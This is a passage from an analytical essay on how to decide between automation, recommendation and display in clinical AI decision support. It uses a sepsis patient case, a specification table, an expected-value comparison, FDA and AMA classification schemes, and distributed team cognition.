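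The rule also doesn't match what machines do well. AI models now work through difficult problems in many steps, which Safavi-Naini and colleagues themselves treat as the machine counterpart of System 2. In the decision-stage trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone outscored clinicians using conventional resources. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to do tasks such as spotting contradictory results and missing tests, and it scored 96.5% on them. Another language model had written the tasks, and physicians checked only ten cases for plausibility, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a ward. It is still evidence against the idea that machines can only recognise patterns.

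Insulin dosing is a clearer counterexample because it happens in daily life. Dosing by hand is slow and deliberate, since the person has to count carbohydrates and do arithmetic, yet insulin dosing is the operation-stage task for which automation has shown some of its largest benefits.

The remaining reason for keeping people involved is moral judgement and accountability, but these do not depend on speed either. Deciding at a glance that a patient in pain is exaggerating involves a great deal of moral judgement, while the slower task of calculating the chance of a clot involves little. It would make more sense to ask whether a task requires somebody to weigh values than how quickly they do it.

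Another difficulty, according to the paper, is that software cannot be part of a doctor's intuitive System 1 thinking, because the doctor has to consider its output consciously. Even an instant prediction therefore adds to the doctor's mental work unless the software also takes over the task.

### Encodability, reversibility and human relationships

Safavi-Naini and colleagues add three considerations to the rule, the first of which is encodability. Knowledge that people can write down, such as a guideline, supports automation, while tacit expertise favours augmentation. This conflicts with the rule, because they describe System 1 as working largely outside what clinicians can put into words. They also say that tasks dependent on tacit intuition may remain unsuitable for automation however well a system performs.

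A case described by Sokol and colleagues suggests that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to designing decision support than it may seem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could identify babies who were developing life-threatening infections without seeing blood results, but could not explain how. Researchers went through individual incidents with them and found the signs they had used, some of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. After checking the signs at other hospitals, the researchers turned them into a training programme. Machine learning can also use examples to find patterns that nobody has put into words. Written knowledge still has an advantage, because a doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline line by line.

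Reversibility, which Shujaat's dental framework also uses, is a better guide to how much human oversight an action needs, because it does not depend on any theory of the mind. Irreversible or high-stakes actions need more oversight. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example when an antibiotic order waits for a busy doctor's approval.

Finally, where treatment depends on a relationship between people, a person should do the work even if a machine could. Telling Mrs Hale that she may need another operation is an obvious example. Routine contact can also matter, as it did when Mrs Hale told the nurse about her pain.

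### Starting from the problem or from the job

Sokol and colleagues propose choosing the form of AI separately for each activity, from acquiring data to carrying out a decision. In their scheme, autonomy means software does a task without direct human input. With assistance, the software produces a clue, diagnosis or recommendation for a person to accept or reject. With augmentation, it supports the person's own reasoning, for example by showing several choices with the good and bad consequences of each.

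Their choice depends partly on the kind of problem. A structured problem has a single best answer that someone could in principle find. A semi-structured problem has several reasonable answers, and the answer to an unstructured problem depends on personal preferences. They think automation works best for structured problems in predictable settings.

Mrs Hale's illness includes all of these. Setting a pump to deliver 250 ml in 15 minutes is structured. Choosing how much fluid to give her in total is semi-structured, since NICE and SCCM disagree. Deciding whether she should have a second operation is unstructured, since it depends partly on what she wants. Dividing the work this way avoids the main problem with the System 1 rule, because the pump calculation is structured whoever does it. It helps less when nobody knows what kind of problem they face. For example, choosing an antibiotic looks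 structured until the doctor begins to doubt that the infection is in the abdomen.

Sokol and colleagues also suggest letting doctors simulate a patient's course under different treatments, or under each possible result of a missing test. That would suit the fluid decision, but they have not tested it.

A different approach starts from a particular job, such as that of perfusionists, who run the heart–lung machine during cardiac surgery. For *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited eight perfusionists, some for more than one phase. They interviewed six about their work, showed rough designs to four and tested an interactive prototype with five. The researchers did not observe operations, so the requirements come from what perfusionists said about their work.

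The perfusionists thought fatigue was the main cause of errors, and attributed the fatigue to hours of scanning monitors and answering alarms. They also described noise, competing conversations and records they often had to complete after surgery. A designer working through a stage model could easily miss these problems, because a tired person may fail at any stage, whether noticing, understanding or acting.

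Participants wanted a feed showing what surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses were doing, and advice they were free to ignore. They preferred recommendations to be explained with a decision tree rather than a table of probabilities or a description of what would have to change for a different action to be right. They completed 84% of the set tasks on the prototype without help. Their most common difficulties were filtering the event feed and switching between the surgery and review screens.

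Experts had written the recommendations in advance, so the study did not test a working AI system or whether perfusionists would notice bad advice. The perfusionists' preference for decision trees is not evidence that the trees would help them spot it. The study's most practical point may be that several requirements, including reminders, event tracking and ranked alerts, do not need AI.

### A specification for the sepsis case

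The table below sketches a specification for patients like Mrs Hale. It divides the decision stage in two because clinicians need different kinds of help with the antibiotic and the fluid.

| Stage | Likely error | Support | Authority | Check | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nurse guesses the breathing rate | Sensor counts breaths and updates the score | Automation of the count | Nurse counts by hand on some rounds and when the reading looks wrong | Time from deterioration to review; false alarms per shift |
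| Comprehension | Doctor never considers a leak | List of explanations with findings for and against each | Augmentation | Each finding links to its source, and missing results are visible | Correct cause identified before treatment; unnecessary scans |
| Decision: antibiotic | Doctor chooses a penicillin | One recommended drug with her allergies beside it | Augmentation; nothing happens without approval | Doctor asks Mrs Hale about allergies, and a pharmacist reviews the order | Time to a suitable drug; unnecessary courses; wrong advice followed |
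| Decision: fluid | Doctor applies one rule without considering others | Both guidelines, with her response so far | Augmentation; no single answer | Doctor reassesses her after each dose | Patients harmed by too little or too much fluid |
| Operation | Pump stays at 100 ml an hour | Pump takes its rate from the order | Automation within fixed limits | Nurse confirms the rate and looks at the volume after 15 minutes | First doses delivered on time; wrong rates |

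The sketch automates the count and the pump rate because a nurse can quickly check both against something in the room. It leaves the choice of antibiotic to the doctor because a wrong drug may look reasonable on the screen. For each row, the designer would still have to consider the effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed.

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. At the perception stage, trials show that software can help people find more signs, though mainly in images. The comprehension row relies on small experiments. At the decision stage, clinicians at Penda Health who used AI made fewer errors in their notes, but their patients did not clearly recover better.

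Several of the measures pair a benefit with a possible harm. A hospital that measured only the time to antibiotics could score well by treating every patient who triggered an alarm. Sokol and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 98% of newborns treated for possible sepsis already receive antibiotics unnecessarily or for too long.

The designer also has to test the rows together, because a wrong breathing rate from the sensor would affect the later ones.

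### When a recommendation is worth more than a display

The third row recommends a drug, but the hospital could instead display Mrs Hale's allergies and the guideline and let the doctor choose. A rough calculation can compare the two. Let *e* be the share of patients for whom the software is wrong, *g* the gain when it is right, *f* the chance that the doctor follows it when it is wrong, and *h* the harm if they do. The expected value per patient is

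(1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *f* × *h*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the display and the recommendation are wrong equally often. The display gains 2 points when it is right, because the doctor still has to do most of the work, and it misleads the doctor 20% of the time when it is wrong. The recommendation gains 5 points when it is right, but doctors follow it 60% of the time when it is wrong.

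| Situation | Error rate | Harm | Value of display | Value of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable software | 5% | 40 | 1.50 | 3.55 |
| Less reliable software | 18% | 40 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Reliable software, more dangerous errors | 5% | 150 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Less reliable software, with a check on the recommendation that halves *f* | 18% | 40 | 0.20 | 1.94 |

With a harm of 40, the ranking flips when the error rate passes about 16%. In general, it flips at

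*e* = Δ*g* / (Δ*g* + *h* × Δ*f*)

where Δ*g* is the recommendation's extra gain and Δ*f* is the extra chance that doctors follow it when it is wrong. Here that is 3 / (3 + 40 × 0.4), or 15.8%.

In the third row of the table, which matters for Mrs Hale, the software is as reliable as in the first row, but its mistakes do more harm, as they might on a ward where many patients have severe allergies. This makes the recommendation worth slightly less than the display. A hospital could reasonably use the same software to give recommendations on one ward and displays on another.

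The last row shows the value of a good check if doctors keep accepting correct advice. But in decision-stage experiments, people who had to commit to an answer first became less willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. In this example, the check is still worthwhile as long as the gain from correct advice stays above about 2.9 points.

Real values would be hard to get. Trials with planted errors give some idea of *f*, though doctors may be more suspicious of some errors than others. Estimating *h* means deciding how many late doses are as bad as one allergic reaction. The formula also leaves out interruptions, loss of skill and warnings the software should give but doesn't. It is most useful for showing which assumption the choice depends on.

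### How regulators and billing codes draw the lines

The FDA draws similar distinctions in its guidance of 29 January 2026. Decision support falls outside the legal definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern of measurements. It must work with medical information, such as test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its advice. The first two criteria correspond to the input in the specification table, the third to authority and the fourth to the check.

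The first criterion can give different results for two programs that do much the same job. FDA counts continuous glucose readings as a pattern, but it generally does not count vital signs taken at separate encounters as one. A program that used only the nurse's readings at ten and two o'clock might pass, whereas one connected to a continuous monitor would fail.

Both would probably fail the fourth criterion in an emergency, when staff have little time to check the advice. FDA does not say how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical, but two of its examples give some guidance. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few ordinary measurements, unless the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

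FDA has changed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the 2022 guidance accepted only software that offered a list of options. Critics said this forced developers to invent choices where guidelines pointed to a single answer. FDA now makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate, which largely answers that complaint, though it still says that a specific directive fails the third criterion. A list is also a limited safeguard. In Sivaraman and colleagues' decision-stage study, doctors were much more likely to consider a treatment when the display merely mentioned it.

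FDA treats software that only sharpens a scan as a device, but it may not enforce device requirements for software that recommends an antibiotic if the decision is not urgent. The regulatory boundary therefore does not follow the degree of automation. This makes some sense if the aim is to let clinicians check the result, since a doctor can read the guideline behind a recommendation but cannot easily tell what a program has done to an image.

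The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies AI for a different purpose. It maintains CPT, the codes American doctors use to report and bill for their services. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 codes accepted under its AI categories, up from one in 2021.

The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a new measure or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software turns its inputs into a different kind of information, such as an index or a risk score. Autonomous software interprets the data independently and either reaches a definitive diagnosis or recommends specific management.

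The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, a physician has to implement or reject the recommendation, so software classed as autonomous can still leave the final decision entirely to a physician. At Level II, the software allows a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes.

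The revision was meant to clarify the boundary between assistive and augmentative output, but some doubt remains. Assistive output may include phrases such as "risk for", while a risk score is augmentative. A message that Mrs Hale is at risk of sepsis could therefore fall into a different category from a message that her risk is 30%.

The next table applies four schemes to programs for Mrs Hale. The entries are interpretations of the definitions, not official rulings.

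| Program | Clinical World Model | Sokol and colleagues | AMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on her CT scan | Augmentation | Assistance | Assistive | Device |
| Sepsis risk score from a continuous monitor | Augmentation | Assistance | Augmentative | Device |
| Urgent antibiotic recommendation that needs approval | Augmentation | Assistance | Autonomous, Level I | Device |
| Antibiotic order with a ten-minute veto | Between augmentation and automation | Closest to autonomy | Autonomous, Level II | Device |

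Different people describe the third program as "augmentation", "assistance" or "autonomous", so a hospital that asks a manufacturer for augmentative software could get something quite different from what it wanted. Specifying what happens to the order if nobody responds would be safer.

### Thinking spread across a team

Most of these schemes design a program to support one person's thinking. Researchers who study distributed cognition object that much of the thinking in complex work happens across people, tools and routines. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed this idea by studying ship navigation and airline cockpits. The nurse on the ward knows that Mrs Hale's pain has got worse, the record lists her allergy, the radiologist has seen the gas and the surgeon knows how difficult the join was. The doctor on call may never have all of this at once.

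A tool that helps one person can still weaken the team's checks. A doctor may approve an order quickly because a pharmacist will see it next, and the pharmacist may check it less carefully because they assume the software has already checked for allergies.

Hospital staff also share clinical data and reuse them for different decisions, as Zikos and DeLellis (2018) point out in *CDSS-RM*, an earlier design model for hospital decision support. A test that one doctor ordered to make a diagnosis may later guide another doctor's choice of treatment. In the same way, the surgical team could read a risk score at eight in the morning as a diagnosis, when it was meant to prompt a quick look at Mrs Hale at two.

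Safavi-Naini and colleagues address part of this problem when they discuss chains of AI agents. A clinician may carefully review one program's output without knowing that a later program in the chain acts without review. They suggest that a chain should not present its output with more authority than its most restricted part allows, unless somebody has set rules for the whole chain. This would help with connected software but does not cover the pharmacist and the doctor who each rely on the other.

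Sokol and colleagues see distributed cognition as an opportunity too. Doctors rely on laboratory results without understanding the chemistry, because manufacturers, regulators and laboratory staff are responsible for making the machines work. A hospital could use an AI system in a similar way if it had equivalent arrangements. For example, somebody would have to check the system's accuracy after each update and have the authority to switch it off.

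To meet the objection, the sepsis specification needs several additions:

- **Recipients.** It should say who sees each output first, who else will see it later and who has to respond.
- **Displaced work.** It should list the visits, conversations and checks that the tool is likely to replace, and say which of them staff must keep.
- **Record and handover.** Each output should carry its time, its source and a note of whether a person confirmed it. The morning team could then read "possible leak, suggested by software at 2.40, doctor agrees, surgeon not yet called".
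- **Maintenance and failure.** It should name the people who monitor the tool and say how the ward will work without it.

The hospital would also have to test the tool with a whole team. In a simulation, staff could enter the false breathing rate of 16, see whether anyone caught the mistake, and measure how long the patient waited for treatment. Testing the doctor alone would miss a nurse who noticed the error but assumed the software had already corrected it.

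The event feed in the perfusion study is one attempt to support a team directly by showing each member what the others are doing. The perfusionists liked the idea, but Seelam and colleagues did not measure whether it improved anyone's awareness of the operation. The feed would also add another display for people who already blame their errors on hours of watching monitors.
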